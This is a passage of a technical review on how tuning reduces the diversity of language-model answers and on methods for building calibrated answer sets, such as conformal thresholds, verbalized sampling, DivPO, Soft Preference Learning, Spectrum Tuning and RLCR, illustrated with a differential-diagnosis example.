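The method of Quach and colleagues produces no set if no combination of thresholds passes the test. This can happen when the model rarely generates a correct answer within the allowed number of samples. A loss of diversity affects the guarantee at this point, because no threshold can select an answer that was never sampled.

For the patient with four possible diagnoses, five samples miss the actual disease 17% of the time before sharpening and 30% of the time afterwards. A user can therefore get an error rate of at most 20% with the original model but not with the sharpened one, even by keeping all five samples. Drawing more samples lowers both error rates, but the sharpened model needs many more to reach the same rate.

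| Error target | Samples needed before sharpening | Samples needed after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 12 |
| 10% | 8 | 49 |
| 5% | 13 | 150 |

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this limit before they choose a threshold. For each of $n$ held-out questions, the model writes $K$ answers. Let $l_i$ be 1 if none of the answers to question $i$ is correct, and 0 otherwise. The *minimum achievable risk* is

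$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i$$

With 99 held-out patients, the original model's 17 misses give it a minimum of 0.17, and the sharpened model's 30 misses give it a minimum of 0.30. If the user's target is above the minimum, the method scores each sampled answer for reliability and finds the strictest cut-off that still meets the target on the held-out questions.

The theorem in the paper covers any target at or above $\alpha_{\min}$, which is slightly too broad. The rule for choosing the cut-off adds $1/(n+1)$ to the error rate to allow for the new question, so the lowest target it can certify is $\alpha_{\min} + 1/(n+1)$. The difference is 0.01 with 99 held-out patients and 0.0005 with the 2,000 held-out questions that Li and colleagues used for each dataset.

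They drew 20 answers per question from five post-trained models on six datasets, including two of medical questions. When the target risk was below the minimum achievable, the sets usually missed it. Otherwise, the sets contained a correct answer about as often as the target required, or more often. Holding out only 10% of the questions gave much the same result. Changing the reliability score mostly affected the size of the sets, not how often they contained a correct answer. Merging near-duplicate answers made the sets smaller.

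Further samples lowered the minimum by less and less. Some of this is inevitable because the first samples contain the most likely answers, but the sampling settings can also impose a fixed limit. Li and colleagues used *top-p sampling* at 0.9, which at each step draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least 90%. If each of the four diagnoses were a single token, this setting would exclude D before sharpening, and both C and D afterwards. The error rate would then be at least 5% for the original model and 20% for the sharpened one, however many samples the user drew.

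The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator recognizes a correct answer. Li and colleagues accept an answer if a model scores its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher. Sentences that name different diseases can score this high, so a set could meet its target without naming the right disease. They found the same pattern with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, but those cut-offs accept even looser matches.

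The experiments establish that sampling has a minimum error rate, but they cannot show how much tuning raises it because every model in the study was already tuned. Researchers could measure this effect by drawing the same number of answers from a base model and its tuned versions and comparing their minimum error rates.

### Sets built from disagreement between models

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) choose the size of each set without a target hit rate. They train five adapters, which are small add-ons, for the same instruct model, using different settings and resampled training data. Each adapter gives a probability for every candidate answer. They drop an answer only if its highest probability across the five adapters is below another answer's lowest.

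Suppose the adapters' probabilities range from 0.40 to 0.60 for diagnosis A, from 0.20 to 0.42 for B, from 0.10 to 0.20 for C and from 0.02 to 0.08 for D. The rule keeps both A and B because B's highest probability, 0.42, is above A's lowest, 0.40. It drops C and D because their highest probabilities are below 0.40.

For free-text answers, a search generates likely candidates, and the adapters group those with the same meaning. The search can't explore every answer, so the rule adds the unexplored probability to the top of each range, which makes it less likely to drop an answer.

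Across three models and three question-answering tasks, these credal sets contained the correct answer for 76–91% of questions. Equally large sets of samples from the same models without adapters contained it for 66–86%. The comparison favours the credal sets because only the adapters had trained on data from these tasks.

A fairer comparison takes the most likely answers from the average of the five adapters. When this method gave each question as many answers as the credal rule did, the hit rates were the same. The credal rule therefore helps by choosing how many answers each question gets, and this benefit was often small. For one model on conversational questions, sets averaging 2.65 answers had a hit rate of 90%, compared with 89% for a fixed three. On trivia without a reference passage, another model's sets averaged 7.2 answers and had a hit rate of 76%, compared with 70% for a fixed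 three.

These sets have no guaranteed hit rate. Replacing the passages that the conversational questions were about reduced the hit rate from 87–90% to 24–28%. The sets grew, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing evidence.

The rule also works poorly for problems like differential diagnosis, because it depends on disagreement between adapters rather than the number of plausible answers. If all five adapters gave the four diagnoses their true probabilities, the rule would keep only A and miss the disease in half of these patients. A conformal rule with a 90% target would keep A, B and C. Manchingal and colleagues propose conformal calibration of the probability ranges as future work.

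## Experiments that restore diversity

Restoring diversity improves an answer set only if the added answers are distinct and correct. The benefit shrinks if individual answers get worse, and users need to know whether the confidence assigned to each answer is still reliable. Researchers have tested new prompts, which leave the model unchanged, and new training methods. Both can greatly increase the number of distinct correct answers. Only two of the methods below have calibration tests, which cover single answers rather than whole sets.

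### Why raising the temperature is not enough

Sharpening, as the theory describes it, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power. The temperature setting instead flattens the model's probabilities one token at a time. The two operations cancel when an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but not when it is longer. Slocum and colleagues compare the two kinds of temperature:

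$$\text{token by token: } \prod_i \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})^{1/t}}{Z(y_{<i})} \qquad \text{whole answer: } \frac{\pi(y)^{1/t}}{Z}$$

Here $t$ is the temperature, $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and each $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the first formula, $Z$ depends on $y_{<i}$.

For example, suppose a model answers "kidney stone" with probability 0.40, and "acute appendicitis", "acute pancreatitis" and "acute cholecystitis" with probability 0.20 each. Suppose also that tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, so it should reverse the change. The table treats each word as one token.

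| Answer | Before tuning | After tuning | Temperature 2, token by token | Temperature 2, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stone | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Each "acute" diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Raising the ordinary, token-by-token temperature recovers little of the lost diversity. After tuning, the model starts with "kidney" 57% of the time and "acute" 43%, which is already close to even. The three words that can follow "acute" are equally likely, so raising the temperature does not change their probabilities.

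A higher temperature also adds errors to long answers. Slocum and colleagues print a two-sentence story, written by a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, that begins in ordinary English and breaks down into misspelt words and fragments of code. When Lanchantin and colleagues varied the temperature in their persona task, quality fell sharply. Moderate increases can still help, as they did in most of Le Bronnec and Yokota's comparisons, but a user can't raise the temperature far enough to recover all the diversity that tuning removed.

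### Asking for a distribution

*Verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, only requires a different prompt. Instead of asking for one answer, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities. Adapted to the patient with four possible diagnoses, their template might read:

> Give five possible diagnoses for this patient, each with a numeric probability. Sample them at random from the full distribution.

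In another version, the user asks only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. Lowering the threshold made creative writing more diverse. For this patient, a threshold of 0.10 would exclude A, B and C if the model estimated their probabilities correctly, so the prompt could help find a neglected diagnosis but could not produce a complete list.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request, but that the typical reply depends on the request. If asked for a joke, the model tells the most familiar one. If asked for five jokes, it lists different ones and treats them as equally likely. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it should produce something close to the distribution it learned in pretraining. In the ICML version of the paper, they say more cautiously that the prompt relieves the pressure to produce one typical answer.

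For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in meaning as asking for one piece at a time. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Comparing the average ratings separates the effect of asking for a list from the effect of also asking for probabilities.

| Task | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
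|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list accounts for almost all of the improvement. For stories, only the version with probabilities made a noticeable difference.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the diversity lost in tuning is restored by verbalized sampling, using poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With separate requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% through the later stages of tuning. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter for separate requests. These figures measure only how much the poems vary, so the poems could vary as much as the base model's without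 covering the same range.

Verbalized sampling sometimes lowered quality. It raised the diversity of GPT-4.1's stories from 19.0% with separate requests to 29.2%, but their quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 59.7 to 54.5. Asking for further sets of stories in the same conversation brought the score back up to 58.9, with a diversity of 30.8%. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones and lost less quality.

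### Questions with many correct answers

The experiment most relevant to answer sets used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from each of eight finished assistants. List prompts asked for 20 answers at a time. The table gives the averages across models.

| Prompt | Set recall | Share of responses that were correct |
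|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 10% | 100% |
| Separate requests, reasoning first | 8% | 100% |
| One answer at a time in one conversation | 51% | 96% |
| List | 64% | 96% |
| List with probabilities | 67% | 96% |
| List with probabilities, reasoning first | 68% | 96% |
| Lists with probabilities in one conversation | 71% | 96% |

The models could evidently produce many correct answers that they almost never gave when asked for just one. Asking for a plain list recovered most of them, and asking for probabilities as well added only three percentage points on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain list did slightly better than the list with probabilities (67% versus 66%).

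The 71% in the last row may result more from continuing the conversation than from asking for probabilities. A model that sees its earlier lists can avoid repeating them, but the plain lists came from separate requests. For Claude 4 Sonnet, adding probabilities to a list raised set recall only from 60% to 61%, while continuing the conversation raised it to 80%. The experiment did not include plain lists continued in one conversation, which a fair test would need.

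These questions require no reasoning, and the models already know the answers. The benefit was much smaller on 300 harder factual questions with one correct answer each. With five responses, the average hit rate was 43.0% for separate requests, 43.8% for a list and 44.8% for a list with probabilities. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose to 47.3% for separate requests and 48.5% for a list with probabilities. The smallest of these differences may be noise. In one model's results, the hit rate is lower than the accuracy of the first answer, which is impossible if both come from the same responses.

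### What the stated probabilities represent

Zhang and colleagues compared the stated probabilities with how often each answer appears in text, not with its chance of being correct. They asked models for every possible answer to "Name a US state" with its probability, and averaged ten replies. They then counted how often each state's name appeared in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Giving every state the same probability would have produced a divergence of 0.44, so the stated probabilities reflected which states people write about more.

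But every state is a correct answer, so the probability that "Ohio" is correct is 1, however often it appears in the text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, also describes verbalized sampling as tested mainly for diversity, with its probabilities compared to text frequencies.

The two meanings coincide when exactly one answer can be correct and the model's probabilities are accurate. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, a probability of 0.30 for B would then be both how often the model should give B and how often B is right. The two can differ when several answers are correct. Asked which over-the-counter drug treats a headache, a model might name ibuprofen 60% of the time, although ibuprofen is certainly a correct answer. A user who wants to know whether each answer is right should therefore ask for the probability that it is correct, not the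 probability that the model will sample it.

The harder factual questions could have provided a calibration test, because each had one correct answer and the models stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report only how often the answer with the highest stated probability was correct. This was 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the first answer in a plain list. The comparison tests whether the probabilities rank the answers well, but not whether their sizes are accurate. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites earlier research in which models usually stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, but asking for several guesses with probabilities reduced their calibration error.

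### Lists of solutions to one problem

Listing alternatives can also make the answers worse. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from five Qwen3 models. The first method sampled five solutions independently. In the second, the model wrote a list of solutions and chose its length. In the third, the model wrote one solution at a time, with the earlier ones in its context. The table averages the published results over the five models. The distinct-steps column gives the share of arithmetic steps in a set that differ from one another.

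| Method | Solutions per set | Distinct steps | Average accuracy | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.7 | 36% | 91% | 94% |
| List | 3.1 | 61% | 87% | 89% |
| One at a time | 4.8 | 63% | 85% | 89% |

Troshin and colleagues conclude that lists and sequential prompts increase diversity at comparable quality. That conclusion is generous, because the hit rate fell for every model with both methods. The lists were shorter than the independent sets, so they had fewer chances to include a correct answer or repeat a step. Sequential sets were about as long as the independent ones, so they allow a fairer comparison. Much of their drop in hit rate comes from Qwen3-14B, which fell from 96% to 83%. Some of the drop may also come from solutions that the scoring program couldn't read.

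Each problem has only one correct answer, so the methods could not increase the number of correct answer classes. They produced more varied ways of reaching that answer. The study did not measure calibration.

Other comparisons of independent and sequential sampling give mixed results. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), independent sampling levelled off at 11 distinct solution paths out of 500 generated, and asking for five or ten different paths per request uncovered strategies that independent sampling missed. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent samples combined by majority vote did better than sequential attempts on competition mathematics for all three models tested.

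Asking a model for a different answer does little harm when the question has 50 correct answers, but it can do a lot of harm when most alternatives are wrong. This is consistent with VTC-Bench, where chained attempts helped with molecule design and hurt diagnosis.

### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft Preference Learning (SPL) changes preference tuning itself. Instead of one weight for the whole KL penalty, Slocum and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the entropy and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model:

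$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, this is the ordinary objective. A larger $\alpha$ spreads the answers more widely without also holding the model closer to the reference. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{SPL}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The method therefore acts as a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ on whole answers, which the ordinary temperature setting cannot provide, and it preserves their ranking. In the earlier example where tuning cubed the probabilities of the four diagnoses, setting $\alpha/\beta$ to 3 would restore the original probabilities exactly.

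If 60% of raters prefer answer $y$ and the reference model is neutral between two answers, ordinary DPO or RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would give $y$ about 98% of the time. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduces this to 88%, and setting it to 1 gives 60%, the raters' own split. Raising $\alpha$ also reduces the reference model's influence. If that model gives $y$ 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 55% of the time at $\alpha = 1$.

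The entropy is over complete texts, so a model can increase it either by rewording one diagnosis or by naming others. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method produces more distinct answers.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with SPL, then drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations, and in six it also did better than DPO with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Quality fell as $\alpha$ increased, but the responses never became mostly nonsensical, even at a ratio of 11.

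They also tested repeated sampling on mathematics problems, using another Mistral model. Ordinary DPO had the highest hit rate on easy and medium problems. SPL did better only on hard problems with many samples. After 128 attempts at the hard grade-school problems, its hit rate was 10% higher than that of DPO and 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's hit rate after 128. With only a few attempts, concentrating on the most likely solution worked better. Each problem has one correct answer, so the results show that SPL can improve the chance of finding it, not that SPL produces more distinct correct answers.

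Of the methods in this group that change preference tuning, only SPL was also tested for calibration. On two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the probabilities of the answer letters less calibrated than those of the fine-tuned model it started from. As the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ increased, the calibration error fell and soon dropped below that of the starting model. Accuracy stayed close to DPO's, and ratios slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and calibration.

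This supports the theory that ordinary preference tuning sharpens probabilities too much. It is weaker evidence for the practical value of SPL for calibration, because raising the temperature can already correct much of the overconfidence in single-letter answers. It also provides no direct evidence about agreement between free-text samples or about stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

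### Preferring rare good answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the training objective of DPO but changes which answers it compares. For each training prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues build a pair as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form the good group, and answers near the bottom form the poor group. A percentage $\rho$ sets how much of the range each group covers.
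3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

Suppose $\rho$ is 30% and the pool contains these four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | 9 | 0.40 |
| Rare and good | 8 | 0.05 |
| Common and poor | 2 | 0.30 |
| Rare and poor | 1 | 0.02 |

The scores span 8 points, so answers above 6.6 count as good and those below 3.4 count as poor. A standard method would train the model to prefer the answer that scored 9 to the one that scored 1, whereas DivPO trains it to prefer the rare answer that scored 8 to the common one that scored 2. The developer can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability, by the frequency of its words, or by asking another language model.

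In the persona task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Every reply in the required format earned the same reward, so the good and poor groups each contained all the valid replies. Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid replies so the model would keep to the format. They then drew 10,000 replies from each model. The last column below is the average share of distinct values multiplied by the number of valid replies.

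| Model | Valid replies | Distinct values among valid replies | Approximate number of distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| Offline DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

The paper describes online DivPO as 45.6% more diverse than online DPO, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the DivPO model produced more than six times as many distinct values. Average quality scores from a separate reward model hardly changed. A reply counted as valid if it had the right format, even if it named an invented city.

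Diversity increased with a small loss of quality in a second task, which asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, the model used 74.6% more distinct words than after DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model wrote full stories from these words, the increase in distinct words shrank to 15%, and the quality score was about 2% lower. Raising $\rho$ to 50% increased diversity further but also reduced quality further.

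Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity and quality in these experiments but not calibration. They aim to make equally good answers equally likely, which suits a question with several correct answers. For a patient with one unknown disease, this aim could have the same drawback as Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, because equally acceptable diagnoses can have very different probabilities.

### Training on many outputs for the same task

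Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, train base models with supervised learning instead of preference comparisons. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, set some sources aside for testing, and trained on the tasks from the rest. The tasks include survey answers, poems in a given form, and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss applies only to the outputs.

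When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by giving each output that fits a probability proportional to how often it occurs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer the distribution they came from. This method resembles the survey fine-tuning of Skobelev and colleagues but covers a much wider range of tasks.

Sorensen and colleagues counted distinct correct answers on 22 tasks with many valid outputs, using a program to check validity. They drew 100 outputs per task at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average number of distinct valid outputs across three model families, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. None of the prompts asked for a list.

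| Prompt | Base model | Finished assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When prompted with only a description, base models rarely produced valid outputs, while the assistants produced valid outputs but repeated them. Spectrum Tuning improved on both kinds of model. Most of its advantage over the base model disappears when the prompt includes examples, so a user with access to a base model can get much of the benefit without further training. The counts are based on exact text, so two spellings of one answer would count separately.

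Output diversity depends heavily on the training data. Sorensen and colleagues trained the same models in the same way on either Spectrum data or an equal number of examples from ordinary skill and knowledge tasks. Given only a description, the models produced 21.8 distinct valid outputs after training on Spectrum data and 12.7 after training on the ordinary tasks.

Spectrum Tuning makes models somewhat less useful as assistants. Given only a description, the tuned models produced valid outputs more than 60% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the finished assistants. On tests of general ability, they scored about as well as their base models and worse than the assistants. On one set of open-ended prompts, they produced significantly more distinct valid responses, as judged by humans, than either the base models or the assistants. On another set, which contained more specific instructions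 such as word limits, they did about as well as the base models.

### Matching opinion and being correct

Sorensen and colleagues also measured calibration, using the probabilities the models assigned to answer labels. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over five multiple-choice datasets.

| Model family | Base model | Finished assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
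| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were far better calibrated than the Gemma and Qwen assistants and slightly better calibrated than the base models. The Llama assistant was already well calibrated, so not all finished assistants have poor calibration. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the assistants had been through all of their developers' training stages.

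In most of these datasets, however, an answer counts as correct if it matches what a particular person said or preferred. A model that gives an answer 0.7 confidence is calibrated if the person gives that answer 70% of the time. This is a real form of calibration, but the model is predicting people's choices, not whether their beliefs are true.

Other tests compared the models' probabilities with the spread of answers in a population. Spectrum Tuning came closer to that spread than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched the base model in 10 and did worse in one. The assistants were further from it than the base models in all but one comparison.

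Matching a population's opinions can conflict with being correct. Suppose that, of 100 doctors who see the patient with four possible diagnoses, 70 name A, 20 name B and 10 name C. A model that matched the doctors would give A a probability of 0.70, but only half of such patients have A, so the model would be overconfident by 0.20. If an evaluator used the doctors' answers as the target, a model with the true probabilities would look too diverse, with a collision ratio of 0.68, where 1 is a match.

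Slocum and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its answers match the distribution of raters' preferences, which SPL with $\alpha = 1$ is meant to achieve. If 60% of raters prefer a wrong diagnosis to the right one, such a model would also favour the wrong diagnosis. The paper's multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because they compare the model's confidence with factual answers.

One of the population tests used artificial random draws instead of human opinions, so the true probability of every outcome was known. The distance from the true distribution, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.02 to 0.05 for Spectrum Tuning and 0.06 to 0.12 for the base models. The training can therefore improve probability estimates in a simple setting. Estimating the probability of a disease also requires medical knowledge, and none of the experiments tested whether Spectrum Tuning makes a list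 of diagnoses better calibrated.

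## Experiments that train a model to write a calibrated answer set

Soft Preference Learning and Spectrum Tuning change how a model spreads its probability over answers, but neither trains the model to state its confidence. Researchers have tried training this directly, for single answers and for whole lists, by making the stated confidence part of the reward. Their experiments use questions with known answers, so the reward depends on correctness rather than raters' preferences.

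### Why honest confidence earns the most

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, writes an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

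Suppose the answer is correct with probability $p$. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$, so stating $q = p$ maximizes the average reward for any given answer. That maximum is $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

For the patient with four possible diagnoses, naming A with a confidence of 0.50 gives an average score of 0.25. Naming A with a confidence of 0.90 gives an average of only 0.09, the same as naming B with a calibrated confidence of 0.30.

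The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by naming a disease the patient certainly doesn't have and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues also show that some other proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier score. At a stated confidence of $q$, the logarithmic score penalizes a wrong answer by $-\log(1-q)$ and a right one by $-\log q$. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, therefore earns $0.50 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer.

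RLCR doesn't make repeated answers more diverse. The best policy for this patient is to answer A every time with a confidence of 0.50, which is calibrated but always leaves out the other three answers.

### Tests on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotPotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other datasets.

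| Model | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After RLVR, the calibration error equaled one minus the accuracy in both settings, as it would if the model assigned 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of this error on HotPotQA and about half elsewhere, with little or no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, a separately trained RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 after RLVR.

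The improvement comes mainly from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the prompt that asks it to analyze possible mistakes, its HotPotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without this analysis.

The written analysis may also be a poor guide to how the model arrived at its forecast. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, 2026) reports that ordinary training on chains of thought corrupts the reasoning, so the forecast no longer follows from it.

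A user can withhold less reliable answers by discarding any whose RLCR confidence falls below a cut-off. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with a method that directly rewards "I don't know", giving it a smaller reward than a correct answer but a larger one than a wrong answer. On mathematics problems, the direct method produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones for both of the Qwen3 base models they trained. Good calibration on average therefore doesn't guarantee the best decisions about which answers to withhold.

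Damani and colleagues also checked whether confidences in competing answers were consistent. They sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added the averages. When only one answer can be correct, the total should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on HotPotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets. The total confidence of a set assembled from separate RLCR samples can therefore be too high, even though RLCR trains the confidence in each answer to be calibrated.

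### Rewarding several answers in one reply

Puri and colleagues extend the method to lists. The model writes $K$ answers in one reply and earns one point for each correct answer. If two of the answers are the same, it earns nothing. This plain version, multi-answer RLVR, doesn't train confidence. Multi-answer RLCR also asks for a confidence $q_i$ in each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

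$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

As in the single-answer case, the best confidence for each answer is its true probability of being correct. When the confidences equal these probabilities, replacing an answer with a more likely one always raises the average reward, so the best list contains the $K$ most likely answers. For the patient with four possible diagnoses and $K = 3$, the average reward is 0.75 for the list A, B, C and 0.68 for A, B, D.

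The best list therefore has a hit rate of 95% for such patients. Single-answer RLVR, if it fully succeeded, would train the model to name A every time, so three samples would have a hit rate of 50%.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B with lists of three answers. On DDXPlus, the dataset of synthetic patients, the answer key was the reference differential diagnosis. Each HotPotQA question had one correct answer but lacked some or all of the evidence. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, any program that passed the tests counted as correct. For comparison, Puri and colleagues sampled the single-answer models three times and also asked them for a list without further training.

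| Dataset and method | Correct answers per set, as reported | Accuracy of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, RLVR, three samples | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| DDXPlus, RLVR, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| DDXPlus, multi-answer RLVR | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| DDXPlus, multi-answer RLCR | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| HotPotQA, RLVR, three samples | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| HotPotQA, RLVR, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| HotPotQA, multi-answer RLVR | 0.27 | 0.19 |
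| HotPotQA, multi-answer RLCR | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| MBPP, RLVR, three samples | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| MBPP, RLVR, asked for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| MBPP, multi-answer RLVR | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| MBPP, multi-answer RLCR | 1.38 | 0.48 |

(For three samples, the "first answer" is one picked at random.)

Training on lists gave more correct answers on all three datasets. On DDXPlus, asking the single-answer model for a list produced less than a third of the gain. Listing three diagnoses also took fewer tokens than drawing three separate samples (an average of 677, compared with 1,191), because the model reasoned only once.

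The difference in variety grew with more attempts. Ten lists of three contained about eight distinct diagnoses on average, twice as many as thirty single-answer samples did.

The accuracy of the first diagnosis, however, fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The single-answer model's accuracy fell to the same level when it was asked for a list, so the loss seems to come from answering in list form more than from the new training. The plain reward doesn't correct this, because a list earns the same points in any order. A user who reads only the first entry would do better with the single-answer model.

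The improvement on programming might have been smaller against a stronger single-answer baseline. The single-answer RLVR model got 29% of its programs right, while the untrained model, asked for a list, got 34% of its first programs right.

### How many of the three diagnoses were correct

Puri and colleagues define "coverage" with the formula for set precision, but their MBPP figures are counts, and the DDXPlus figures in their comparison of list lengths appear to be shares. The 0.79 in the main DDXPlus results is less clear, but a count of 0.79 correct diagnoses per list of three fits the first-answer figure much better than a share does, and implies a set precision of about 0.26. If 0.79 were a share, about 2.4 of every three diagnoses would be correct. Since the first is correct only 42% of the time, the other two would have to be correct 97.5% of the time on average, even though the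 model treats the first as the most likely.

But the comparison of list lengths gives 0.68 for lists of three, which would mean about two correct diagnoses per list if the figure is a share. The two parts of the paper may use different answer keys as well as different normalizations. The methods rank the same however the main figures are read, but a clinician couldn't tell from those figures how many entries to trust.

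Neither reading gives set recall, because a patient's reference list can be much longer than three.

### What the confidence penalty changed

Puri and colleagues also asked the models trained without the penalty to state confidences, so they could compare calibration with and without it. The table gives results only for multi-answer models.

| Measure and dataset | Without the confidence penalty | With it |
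|---|---|---|
| Set ECE, DDXPlus | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Set ECE, HotPotQA | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Set ECE, MBPP | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Pooled ECE, DDXPlus | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Pooled ECE, HotPotQA | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Pooled ECE, MBPP | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Mean Brier score, DDXPlus | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Mean Brier score, HotPotQA | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Mean Brier score, MBPP | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The DDXPlus result is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to write an answer set with accurate set-level confidence. The penalty removed most of the calibration error while losing almost no correct answers. However, the set-level figure depends on the product formula, which treats the diagnoses as independent.

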